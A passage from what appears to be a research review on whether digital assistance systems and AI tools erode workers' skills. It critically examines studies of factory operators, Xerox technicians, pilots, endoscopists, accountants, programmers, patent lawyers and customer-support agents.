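Wotschack and colleagues conclude that stronger performers can combine the extra knowledge with the instructions, while weaker ones may have too much to take in at once. This is plausible and fits cognitive load theory. Most students who had the introduction said its theory did not help them learn, and some found it confusing, though students who had no introduction said they would have liked one.

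But the researchers sorted the students by their output during the experiment, which the introduction may have changed. If it cut a student's output from eight pieces to six, she would move from the middle group to the lowest and change the averages of both. The table therefore cannot show how the introduction would affect a student who was already weak or strong. Sorting the students by a test of ability taken before the experiment would have avoided this problem.

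The same difficulty affects the claim that the introduction improves performance over time. Students who had it did worse on their second to ninth pieces and better on their tenth to fifteenth. However, only the fastest students made a tenth piece, so the later results come from a different set of people. The Weizenbaum Institute's project summary, *Learning via Digital Assistance Systems*, describes higher productivity and quality "in the long run", but the students worked for no more than an hour and a half.

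Every student learned with the assistance system, which is the more serious limitation for the question of deskilling. Without an unguided group, the experiment cannot show whether guidance helps or hinders students' learning, only whether they learn more when guidance comes with an introduction. The students completed a final production sequence without the system, but Wotschack and colleagues do not report its results separately.

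### Advice that disappears without warning

Bauer and colleagues included people who had never had help, and withdrew help from the others without notice. Their 291 participants, recruited online in Britain, solved twelve logic puzzles presented as investment problems. In each puzzle's five rounds, participants chose between a risky and a safe investment, and the right choice depended on whether a hidden market was "high" or "low".

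Four fictitious experts gave their opinions of the market. Each expert's reliability depended on the state of the economy, which was also hidden and stayed the same for all five rounds. When the economy was good, for example, the first expert was right 80% of the time and the second only 50%. When it was bad, these figures were reversed. Participants knew that there was a pattern and that they would earn more by finding it, but not what it was. After every decision they learned the actual state of the market.

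For the first six puzzles, the researchers also gave 149 randomly chosen participants predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The other 142 worked without predictions throughout.

| Share of correct decisions | Never aided | Aided at first |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles 1–6, when one group had the aid | 60.2% | 71.7% |
| Puzzles 7–12, when nobody had it | 65.1% | 61.9% |

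People who had used the aid did about ten percentage points worse once it was gone. Most of this drop is not evidence of lost skill, since anyone would do worse after losing good advice. In the second half, people who had never had the aid did 3.2 points better than those who had, and this comparison is a better measure of the effect on skill.

This gap is learning that the aided group missed, because nobody had any skill at the puzzles to begin with. The never-aided group scored 55.6% on the first puzzle, which can serve as a rough starting level for everyone. On the seventh puzzle, that group scored 66.1%, a gain of 10.5 points, and the previously aided group scored 61.3%, a gain of 5.7 points. By this estimate, people learned a little over half as much with the aid as without it.

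How they used the aid helps explain this. Over the first six puzzles, they overruled it less and less but got no better at spotting its mistakes. Their scores seem to have improved during this period because they trusted the aid more, rather than because they understood the experts better.

The gap shrank from nearly five points on the seventh puzzle to about two on the twelfth. Bauer and colleagues take this to mean that the aided group caught up, but the group's scores did not rise significantly after it lost the aid, so the narrowing could be due to chance.

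### The role of blind trust

Bauer and colleagues also examined whether people who trusted the aid more learned less. Trusting and sceptical participants might differ in other ways, such as intelligence, so the researchers relied on a chance event instead of comparing the two groups directly. For 12.1% of the aided participants, about 18 people, the model's first prediction happened to be wrong. This was unrelated to their ability but might well make them more sceptical.

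Participants whose model made an early mistake overruled 25.9% of its later predictions, compared with 20.4% for the others, although the model was about equally accurate for both groups. While they had the aid, they did almost as well as the others. After losing it, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the others and 65.1% for people who had never had the aid. The early mistake thus appears to have protected their learning.

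The result is only suggestive, because the difference after the withdrawal misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The test also seems to count each decision as a separate observation, although each person made 30 decisions in that half of the experiment. This would overstate the evidence from only 18 people. The result is still what one would expect from ACT-R, since people who doubt the answer have a reason to work it out themselves.

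### From puzzles to machine faults

The puzzles resemble fault diagnosis in some ways. An operator also has to infer a hidden state from several imperfect signs, and the reliability of each sign may depend on conditions she cannot see. A temperature reading, for example, might be reliable when a machine is cold but misleading when it is hot. If a diagnostic aid gives her only its conclusion, as the model did, she can act on it without learning what the signs mean.

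In other ways the puzzles are a poor model of the job. The pattern was arbitrary, so participants could find it only by watching results, whereas an operator who knows how a heater works can reason about which readings to believe. Colleagues and manuals can help her too. Many diagnostic aids also show the reasons or data behind a conclusion, which might help her learn. But participants found out the right answer after every decision, which operators often do not, as at the yoghurt plant. Operators would therefore have fewer chances to learn from the aid's mistakes.

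The whole experiment also took only about half an hour, and a gap that opens in fifteen minutes might close over months of work, or keep growing. The findings are probably most relevant to recruits who learn to diagnose faults with an unexplained recommendation already on the screen. They are weak evidence about experienced operators, and weaker still about assembly, where following a correct instruction also means doing the physical work. They also do not contradict the space-capsule experiment, whose students had practised diagnosis before they received an aid.

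### Guidance that stays on for months

Factories often have no plan to withdraw the guidance. Büttner and colleagues cite a long-term field study by Funk and colleagues, who found that projected instructions helped untrained workers while they were learning a task. Experts took longer and felt more mental strain when they used the instructions, as did new workers who kept using them after the learning phase. Wotschack and colleagues describe a similar result from Mark and colleagues. People using an assistance system started faster than people using paper instructions but ended up slower, because the system did not let them improve on the prescribed way of working.

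These results give employers a reason to gradually reduce the guidance, even if they care only about output. They don't show that workers lost ability, because both studies timed people while they were using the system. A worker may be slower because she has learned the job and has to wait for instructions she no longer needs, in which case she might work faster without the system.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not yet filled the gap. Gugolya, Varga and colleagues, in *The impact of work instruction simplification on operator performance*, brought eight students back after two weeks to dismantle a battery control unit again. Most were faster than in their first session, but they still had a short version of the instructions. The new experiments on welding and on teaching robots did remove the guidance, but only after a short course of training. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial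 Augmented Reality* (2026), a review, puts the average benefit of augmented reality in training at about 0.6 standard deviations, but adds that most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies, few of which report long-term retention.

A longer retention interval alone would not fill this gap. In the repair experiment, four weeks passed between two sessions of guided work, whereas an assembler may follow the lights thousands of times in four weeks. That much repetition might teach her the sequence even if she doesn't try to learn it, or it might let her stop paying attention to anything except the lights. Only an unaided test after several months of guided work, with a comparison group, could show which.

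## Process knowledge and know-how shared among workers

A recruit who learns a job from projected instructions rarely has to ask colleagues what to do next. This saves them time, but much of a factory's expertise passes between workers through such questions. Operators learn from faults they have dealt with and from faults others have told them about, so a crew can know more than any one of its members.

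Suppose a packaging line has 20 recurring faults, and each of the four operators on a shift can diagnose eight of them. If together they know all 20 and ask each other for help, the shift can handle every fault. If the only operator who understands three of the faults retires, the shift can handle 17. If the operators stop talking to each other, each can handle only eight. Nobody has forgotten anything in either case, so testing the operators one by one would show no loss. A researcher would have to test the crew together to detect it.

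### How photocopier technicians learned from each other

In *Talking about Machines* (2016; first published in 1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr describes how technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers relied on talking about their work. They usually worked alone at customers' offices, but they met for meals whenever they could and told each other "war stories" about difficult repairs.

Stewart Brand, in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, retells one of these stories. Xerox had fitted a copier with an improved circuit board that no longer burned out when a dicorotron, a part that controls the electrical fields used in copying, short-circuited. Instead, the machine shut down and showed error code E053, which pointed to a blown circuit breaker. The manual's list of parts to replace for that code did not include dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours on the fault and solved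 it only because they ran the machine until it failed again and showed a second code, F066, which led them to the dicorotrons but appeared only some of the time. A colleague who had heard the story would know to check the dicorotrons, or at least to keep running the machine until it showed F066.

Stories also helped technicians diagnose faults. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, quotes Orr's explanation that technicians may know many facts about a machine without seeing how those facts fit together. Comparing the case with stories of similar ones lets them try other interpretations, and they can judge how far to believe a story because they know the teller. Technicians solved most of the hard cases Orr observed by reinterpreting facts they already had, which was easier with someone else present.

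The manuals were a poor substitute. According to Brand, when the supply of military-trained technicians ran out after the Vietnam War, Xerox decided to use less skilled people. It replaced explanations of how the machines worked with decision trees that prescribed a series of tests. This closely resembles Braverman's separation of planning from execution. Xerox soon gave up on hiring less skilled technicians but kept the manuals. Good technicians tried to work out the purpose of each test, and they disliked swapping parts until a fault went away because they learned nothing from it.

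Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, argue that people's actual work usually differs fundamentally from the work described in manuals and job descriptions. They add that such descriptions hide what people learn in informal "communities of practice", groups who develop know-how by doing the same work and talking about it. An employer who designs an assistance system around the official job description might therefore end some of this learning without noticing.

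Orr's study shows how technicians used stories, but it does not measure how much worse they would have done without them. The technicians' work also resembles factory maintenance more than assembly. An assembler who builds the same pump all day has fewer puzzles to solve and probably less to learn from stories about them.

### Replacing conversations or recording what experts know

Digital assistance might replace these exchanges. An operator who gets her answers from a screen has less reason to ask a colleague, and she may no longer hear about the machines before and after her own. In *Lernen mit Assistenzsystemen*, Vladova, Wotschack and colleagues cite indications from labour research that workers lose process knowledge when they use assistance systems. Their Potsdam experiment with artificial knee joints could not test this because it had no unguided group.

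A digital system could record what experts know and pass it on to workers they would never have met. For example, an operator on the night shift could look up how the day shift had cleared a fault. But such records can spread some kinds of knowledge while the conversations that carried other kinds become rarer.

Xerox tried to build such a record. Its researchers first developed an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults from built-in rules, and showed it to technicians in 1991. The technicians said it covered only common faults, which everyone already knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips written by technicians. Each tip described a problem, its cause and its solution, and experienced colleagues checked it before it was shared. The technicians who helped design the system chose to have their names attached to their tips rather than be paid for them,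 because they feared payment would reward quantity over quality.

In an early trial in France, 40 technicians used Eureka and 40 similar technicians did not. After two months, the Eureka group's spending on parts and average service time were both about 10% lower. Xerox then gave the database to all 1,300 of its French technicians, who consulted it more than twice a week on average. This is good evidence that a record can spread useful knowledge, although the figures come from the system's developers. Cox adds that Xerox sold Eureka as a product and used its research centre to improve the company's image, so it had reasons to promote the story.

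The trial did not test whether technicians became better or worse at diagnosis without the database. Brand quotes one technician who said that studying other people's solutions had helped him develop his own skills. Another checked Eureka before each visit so he could arrive with the right part. This pleased customers, but it may have left him with less to work out for himself.

Cox argues that the database left out much of what Orr had found. A tip could describe a technical fault but not a particular machine's history or how to deal with a particular customer. This mattered because customers' misuse caused about half of the problems. A tip also gave the conclusion without the conversation in which technicians had tried out different explanations. Cox worked from published accounts, without direct knowledge of the company, and does not deny that Eureka worked.

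Xerox's technicians could use the Eureka database and still talk to one another, because the company also gave them two-way radios. In a six-month trial in Colorado, they said that the radios helped with diagnosis and training new colleagues. When Orr asked whether a message system would do as well, they answered that a typed message cannot convey the stress in someone's voice. Eureka's success therefore provides little evidence of what would happen in a plant where written records replaced conversation.

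### AI assistants in two detergent factories

Kernan Freire and colleagues studied assistants meant to collect and share operators' knowledge. They worked with two detergent factories in different European countries, where two operators typically ran each production line and switched it between more than a hundred products. The managers started the project because they saw large differences in performance between shifts and thought operators were not sharing what they knew. Over two years, the researchers tested four versions and analysed 251 comments.

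| Phase | What the participants tried | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher played the assistant and asked operators over a headset how they had solved faults | 18 |
| 2 | A text chatbot that used data from a simulated production line | 55 |
| 3 | A voice and text assistant connected to the real line, which used a language model for some answers | 60 |
| 4 | A chatbot based on a language model, which searched factory documents and operators' reports of past faults | 118 |

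The article lists 40 participants, mostly operators and managers, though it seems to count some people again when they returned for a later phase.

The participants agreed most on the benefits for solving faults. One operator liked being able to look up what the team had done the last time a problem occurred. Another estimated that a team lost about half an hour a day on each line to problems that someone had already solved. Many expected novices to gain the most, but they disagreed about whether training would become shorter. One operator thought training would take as long as before but newcomers would become more independent.

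Operators who work more independently could also talk to their colleagues less. Under the factories' rules, operators who cannot solve a problem ask other operators, shift leaders or technical staff. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that novices could consult the assistant before asking busy colleagues. This would save the experts time, but it would also give them fewer chances to explain things that novices had not thought to ask about. Several operators said they preferred to learn from people.

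Participants said less about becoming dependent on the assistant. One manager thought it would help as long as operators remained in charge of the work, and an operator called it useful support but not a solution. The researchers worry that relying on AI could weaken operators' problem-solving, and that novices may lack the experience to recognise an answer a language model has made up. They did not measure either effect.

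The comments about contributing knowledge show how hard it is to keep a record complete. One operator said the factory's standard work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and that nobody had time to update them. The factory had bought tablets for documentation years earlier, but operators never adopted them. Managers wanted detailed reports, while operators wanted to enter as little as possible, and one operator said that uploading documents was not part of the job.

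Surveillance was another obstacle. Cameras tracked where people stood so that the assistant could guess which machine they were asking about. The images were anonymous, managers had no access to them, and the workers' council had approved the system. Most operators accepted it, and one wanted more cameras, but another refused to take part, and somebody covered a camera with a sticker. The researchers took the sticker as a rejection and switched the tracking off, although the managers wanted it repaired. The technicians in Colorado had also insisted that managers stay off their radios. Workers who fear that managers will use their words against them have good reason to leave things out, so distrust can make the record less useful to everyone.

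Operators were also less willing to share how they tuned the machines than how they fixed faults. The right settings depend on the temperature of the hall and variations in the raw materials, and one operator said that everyone had their own approach. According to managers, some operators also kept their knowledge to themselves to protect their position. The researchers therefore concentrated on faults, where everyone could see the benefit. This was sensible, but the assistants mostly left out knowledge that the researchers describe as extremely valuable to the factories.

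Kernan Freire and colleagues call their study longitudinal because it followed the project for two years, not because operators used an assistant for that long. In the last two phases, each person tried it for 15 to 30 minutes, and none of the prototypes went into extended use in daily work. The study also did not measure skill.

### Autonomy and informal learning in a German plant

In *Skill Development on the Shop Floor*, Warnhoff and de Paiva Lareiro (2019) found that one assistance system spread expertise and another made it seem unnecessary, both in the same German electrical engineering plant of about 1,000 workers. They interviewed the same people every quarter and observed each at work for five to six hours. Their published results are preliminary and cover January to June 2018.

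One paper looks at informal learning, which happens on the job through experience and help from colleagues. It cites research that attributes 60–70% of skilled workers' competence to this kind of learning. Low-skilled workers may depend on it even more, since they are half as likely as high-skilled workers to take part in formal further training.

The plant gave its shop-floor supervisors a mobile system that showed live machine data, turned machine messages into tasks with suggested solutions, and sent these tasks to employees with the right skills. The supervisors could decide whether and how to use it. Knowledge that had belonged to individual specialists was now available to all the supervisors. One said that specialists no longer needed to spend half a day on the shop floor watching the process, because even a team leader could now evaluate the data. Warnhoff and de Paiva Lareiro conclude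 that the supervisors' freedom in using the system helped them learn, and that they needed their experience more than before to interpret all the information.

Lights showed the assembly workers which part to pick, and a screen displayed every step. The system ran all the time, even for people who had done the task for years. One worker knew the steps "inside out" and said there was no need to think. The workers did have to learn how to start several programs and recover from computer crashes, and they taught each other. Many wanted a larger part in the plant's digital projects, but their tightly timed work left them little opportunity.

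Warnhoff and de Paiva Lareiro conclude that a lack of autonomy hinders informal learning, and that assistance systems can widen the gap between groups of workers if their design reflects existing inequalities. Their conclusion is plausible and fits Baethge-Kinsky's finding that guided assemblers needed to understand more where the firm checked them less often. But the supervisors and assemblers differed in their training, their tasks and the systems they used, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of autonomy. The assemblers might also have had just as little time to learn before the firm introduced the screens.

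The researchers also write that the instructions made the assemblers' experience obsolete. This describes job deskilling, since the worker who knew the steps thoroughly still had that knowledge.

Letting workers decide when to use a system might leave them more room to learn. In *Worker assistance systems*, Möncks, Roth and Bohné (2020) asked executives, instructors and operators for their views. Operators welcomed extensive guidance while they were learning, but experienced ones seemed to reject it for tasks they had mastered. They also strongly preferred to call up help themselves instead of having sensors trigger it. These are opinions, so they do not show that people learn more from help they can switch off.

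### When the experienced workers retire

A record matters more once the people whose knowledge it contains have left. In injection moulding, where machines press molten plastic into a mould, operators repeatedly inspect the products and adjust the settings to maintain quality. *IM-Chat* (2025) warns that the trade could lose decades of unwritten knowledge because veterans are retiring and fewer newcomers are replacing them. It proposes a system of language-model agents to pass that knowledge on.

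Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. *Expert Mind* (2026), which presents an experimental system for preserving expertise in the energy sector, lists recognising patterns, sensing where a fault lies and judging from experience as examples. It argues that manuals and even shadowing programmes for newcomers pass on only what the expert can articulate. This is a fair description of what happens when an expert fills in a form, but it seems too pessimistic about shadowing, since a newcomer can see what the expert looks at and hear the same noise from a bearing.

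Experts may not need to explain their knowledge for someone else to record it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from the observation that tacit knowledge shows in what experts do. A language model can use examples of the situations experts faced and the decisions they made to infer what guided them, and then put it into words for novices. The article demonstrates that this can uncover tacit knowledge and help to transfer it, which weakens the claim that such knowledge can never be written down.

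In a factory, the method would depend on what the plant records. Its data may show that an operator slowed a machine but not the sound that made her do it. A novice may also understand a description of a movement and still need weeks of practice to carry it out.

Even a good record goes out of date. The error code E053 became misleading because Xerox had improved a circuit board, and in the detergent factories the right speed changed whenever someone modified a machine or a product. If such changes made 10% of the correct entries wrong each year and nobody updated them, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the original entries would still be right after five years. An experienced operator may notice that an entry no longer fits the machine, but a newcomer who has learned the job from the record has little to compare it with.

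Some of this updating can happen without the operators. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system at two gas power plants that helps answer operators' questions about the control logic, the rules by which the plant's controllers respond to measurements. One early prototype used an AI model to reconstruct these rules from printouts, and another let a language model plan its own searches. Both added avoidable uncertainty and cost. The final design takes the rules from the authoritative export and tracks versions. Ordinary software does the searching, and the language model mainly explains the results.

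This should keep the answers closer to the plant's actual configuration. However, control logic is knowledge engineers have already written down. It resembles the wiring diagrams in Xerox's manuals, which the technicians trusted because they could trace causes and effects with them. Such diagrams help someone reason about a fault, but they do not contain what operators have learned from past faults.

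Only people who solve new faults can add that knowledge to the shared record, and they may be few. In France, about a fifth of Xerox's 1,300 technicians supplied Eureka's tips. Together, these 260 people added one tip a day, an average of one or two each per year. If newcomers mostly look up answers, fewer of them may become able to write new ones. The record would then depend on a shrinking group of veterans, much as Bainbridge's automated plants depended on former manual operators. One way to test this would have been to compare the tips of technicians who joined Xerox before and after Eureka arrived.

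## What studies of pilots, doctors and office workers add

Factory researchers have rarely taken an assistance system away after months of daily use to see what workers can still do. Researchers studying other occupations have sometimes done this, or have studied people whose tools broke down or disappeared. But few of the best-known studies tested people without the tool after long use at real work and compared the results with earlier scores or a comparison group.

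### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. An autopilot holds the aircraft's course and height, a flight management computer follows the planned route, and the pilots mostly supervise. Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded the flying, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

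The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

Bainbridge expected manual control to deteriorate without use, but these pilots had mostly kept it. The result fits the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which people lost less skill at physical tasks than at cognitive ones. A simpler explanation may be that the pilots kept the skills they went on using, as the students in the space-capsule experiment did. Pilots usually still take off by hand and often land by hand, so they get a little practice on many flights. But when the map display is working, they never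 have to work out their position without it.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the aviation research the best-established template for deskilling and write that automation degrades mental skills but leaves manual ones largely intact. The experiment by Casner and colleagues cannot quite show that any skill degraded, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map, which would be forgone learning or a gap in their training. But the weak results were not due to poor general ability, since the same pilots flew well by hand.

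Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. The study included only 16 pilots, so this idea needs further testing. Weaker skills could also cause the mind-wandering, since a pilot who only half understands what the automation is doing may find it harder to concentrate on it.

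### Doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the lining of the large bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. The doctor still decides whether a spot is a growth, so this is an assistance system. Hospitals already track the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, which researchers can use to measure performance.

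Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this measure at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Colonoscopies were then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers analysed only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 procedures.

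The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Critics object that the two sets of patients differed in characteristics that affect detection rates, as Margondai and colleagues write, citing a published response by Ahmad. Age is one such characteristic. The Hospitalist reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. If the doctors found adenomas in 15% of younger patients, they would find them in about 39% of older ones. For age alone to explain the whole decline, the share of older patients would then have to drop from about 56% to 31%.

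Such a large shift within a few months seems unlikely. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex, and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the change, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. But they could not adjust for differences they did not record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a wider trend could explain the decline. The earlier period was mostly autumn and the later one mostly winter, and the pandemic may have affected who came in for a colonoscopy.

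Critics also point out that the study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. If doctors were busier in the second period, they might have inspected more quickly and missed more, even if their skill had not changed.

The secondary measures are harder to reconcile with a loss of skill. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, yet doctors who overlook adenomas in more patients should normally find fewer in total. However, both measures could still have fallen without the change being statistically significant. Advanced growths also tend to be larger, and a less attentive doctor would probably miss small ones first. The doctors found too few cancers to support either conclusion, with 6 before the change and 8 after it.

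The detection rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, so the result doesn't come from problems at a single clinic. The later colonoscopies that used AI were chosen at random, so doctors are unlikely to have saved the AI for patients with more to find. But this doesn't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones, which remains the main weakness.

Even if the decline is real, lack of practice probably did not cause it. The doctors were still doing plenty of colonoscopies without AI, about 34 each in three months, compared with about 42 earlier. A doctor who has done thousands of procedures is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. A change in attention is a better guess. A doctor who gets used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen may search less actively, even when the AI is off. This would be just as bad for her patients,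 but she might correct it faster than she could rebuild a lost skill.

Margondai and colleagues also note that an earlier randomized trial found that the same class of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious that doctors would come to depend on it. But people can rely on a tool that doesn't improve their results.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it, but some research on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The researchers evaluated only six doctors, so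 one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

### Accountants who lost their software

Office workers sometimes lose a tool for good, which lets researchers study how they manage without it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018), in *The Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a company that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting. Fixed assets are things a firm keeps for years, such as machines and buildings, and accountants spread their cost over the years of use. A press that costs €100,000 and lasts ten years counts as a cost of €10,000 a year. The work gets harder in unusual cases, such as when the firm sells the press after four years and an accountant has to compare the sale price with the remaining €60,000.

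When the software was gone, the accountants found that they no longer fully understood the work it had done for them and had to relearn it. This is close to what would happen if a factory lost a diagnostic aid after years of use. But the researchers relied on interviews and did not test anyone before or after the change. Some of the trouble may have come from the disruption itself, since people make mistakes when they switch to a new way of working, even if they have forgotten nothing.

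In a 2023 article on skill erosion in an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that workers and managers may both fail to notice the erosion while the software is running. This is plausible because the accounts are still correct. A manager can therefore conclude very little from a lack of complaints about lost skill.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the programmer's equivalent of fault diagnosis, probably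 because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what caused them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, programmers who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The same article describes an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which avoids this problem because the researchers varied the tool. Access to an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

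Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted only one session, much like Bauer and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which the aid was taken away. Shen and Tamkin show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not whether the difference would last through a year at work.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not record who used AI, so the study relies on signs of it in how people practised: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a gain in contest rating about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the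 average gain.

Users who qualified for elite contests, where organisers ban AI and supervise competitors in person, showed no significant slowdown. At one of these contests, newer competitors whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams, although this could be due to chance. A possible explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI eliminate people who let it do their practice for them.

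This is one of the few studies to cover years of practice, but it has two weaknesses. Someone may solve more problems at the first attempt without using AI, because she is good at them or picks easier ones. And nobody supervises the Codeforces contests behind the ratings, so some people may have used AI in them, which would make their rating a poor measure of unaided skill. The supervised contests are a better test, but only very good programmers reach them.

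### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that combined random assignment, months of real work and an unaided test. Park (2026) describes the experiment in a detailed Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The participants were 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms. The researchers gave 90 of them an AI writing tool for three months, while the other 43 worked without one.

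Patent lawyers write claims, which define what an invention's owner can stop others from copying. One careless word, such as "essential", can needlessly narrow that protection. After about ten days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product. The second time, they also corrected a draft full of errors, a task for which nobody could use AI. Attorneys from another firm graded all the work without knowing who had the AI tool.

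| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who completed it (without / with the tool) | Lead of the group with the tool, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Only the group with the tool | 35 / 70 | 0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | Only the group with the tool | 31 / 67 | 0.38 |
| Review, day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | 0.32 |

The figure for the review, which comes from the newsletter The Signal, means that lawyers who had worked with AI for three months were, on average, better at reviewing a draft without it. The benefit went to senior lawyers (at least seven years' experience), who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than colleagues who had worked without the tool. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, adds that the juniors' scores included more strong ones and more weak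 ones.

Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). On this reading, people need a foundation of knowledge before they can learn from working with AI. The theory is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 junior lawyers completed the review, 7 of them from the group without the tool. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the juniors' result is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so they could have gained as much as the seniors did or fallen well behind.

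The choice of test also matters. Lawyers who draft with AI spend much of their time checking and correcting what it writes. The flawed draft in the test was also written by AI, so the group with the tool had already practised a very similar task for three months. The study did not test whether these lawyers could draft a patent without AI, which is the skill they were more likely to lose. A factory equivalent would test whether operators can spot a wrong diagnosis, when the main worry is whether they can still diagnose a fault themselves.

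About a third of the lawyers did not finish, but almost equal shares of the two groups did (67% without the tool and 69% with it), so dropouts probably did not distort the comparison much. The original plan, which Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, included a review task in both rounds. An unaided review at the start would have shown how much each lawyer improved.

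Google, which made the tool, ran and paid for the study and employed six of the seven researchers, according to Lichtenberg. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that the law firms regularly drafted patents for Google. Using outside graders who did not know which lawyers had the tool is a good safeguard against bias in the scores, but not against the choice of a task that favours the tool.

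### Customer-support agents during outages

In some jobs, an assistant may teach people things they remember when it stops working. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agents could use, change or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

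The assistant occasionally broke down. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that during these outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned good replies by seeing them repeatedly, much as a newcomer learns by listening to an experienced colleague. Agents also get faster with ordinary experience, but because the assistant was introduced gradually, the researchers could compare these agents with others.

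The evidence from the outages is limited. They were short, so the suggestions were still fresh in the agents' minds, and nobody knows how much the agents would have remembered a few months later. Faster chats are also not always better. Still, the outages were an unplanned test of how agents who had used the assistant in their normal work performed without it.

A randomized trial with 573 management consultants had a different result. For *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues trained some of the consultants to use ChatGPT for data-science tasks they did not know how to do. These consultants did the tasks better than a control group, but the researchers found no evidence that they answered technical questions better afterwards without ChatGPT. One likely reason is that the consultants completed only three tasks, whereas a support agent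 deals with similar complaints every day.

Another reason may be that some people submit what the AI writes without thinking about it, so they have little reason to remember it. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call this "passive pasting" and warn that it may account for some of the gains that novices make in experiments.

How people use the time they save could also matter. In the student experiment by Contractor and Reyes, those who had used AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and later did better when working without it. A support agent who finishes a chat early gets the next customer, so she has to learn from the chats themselves.

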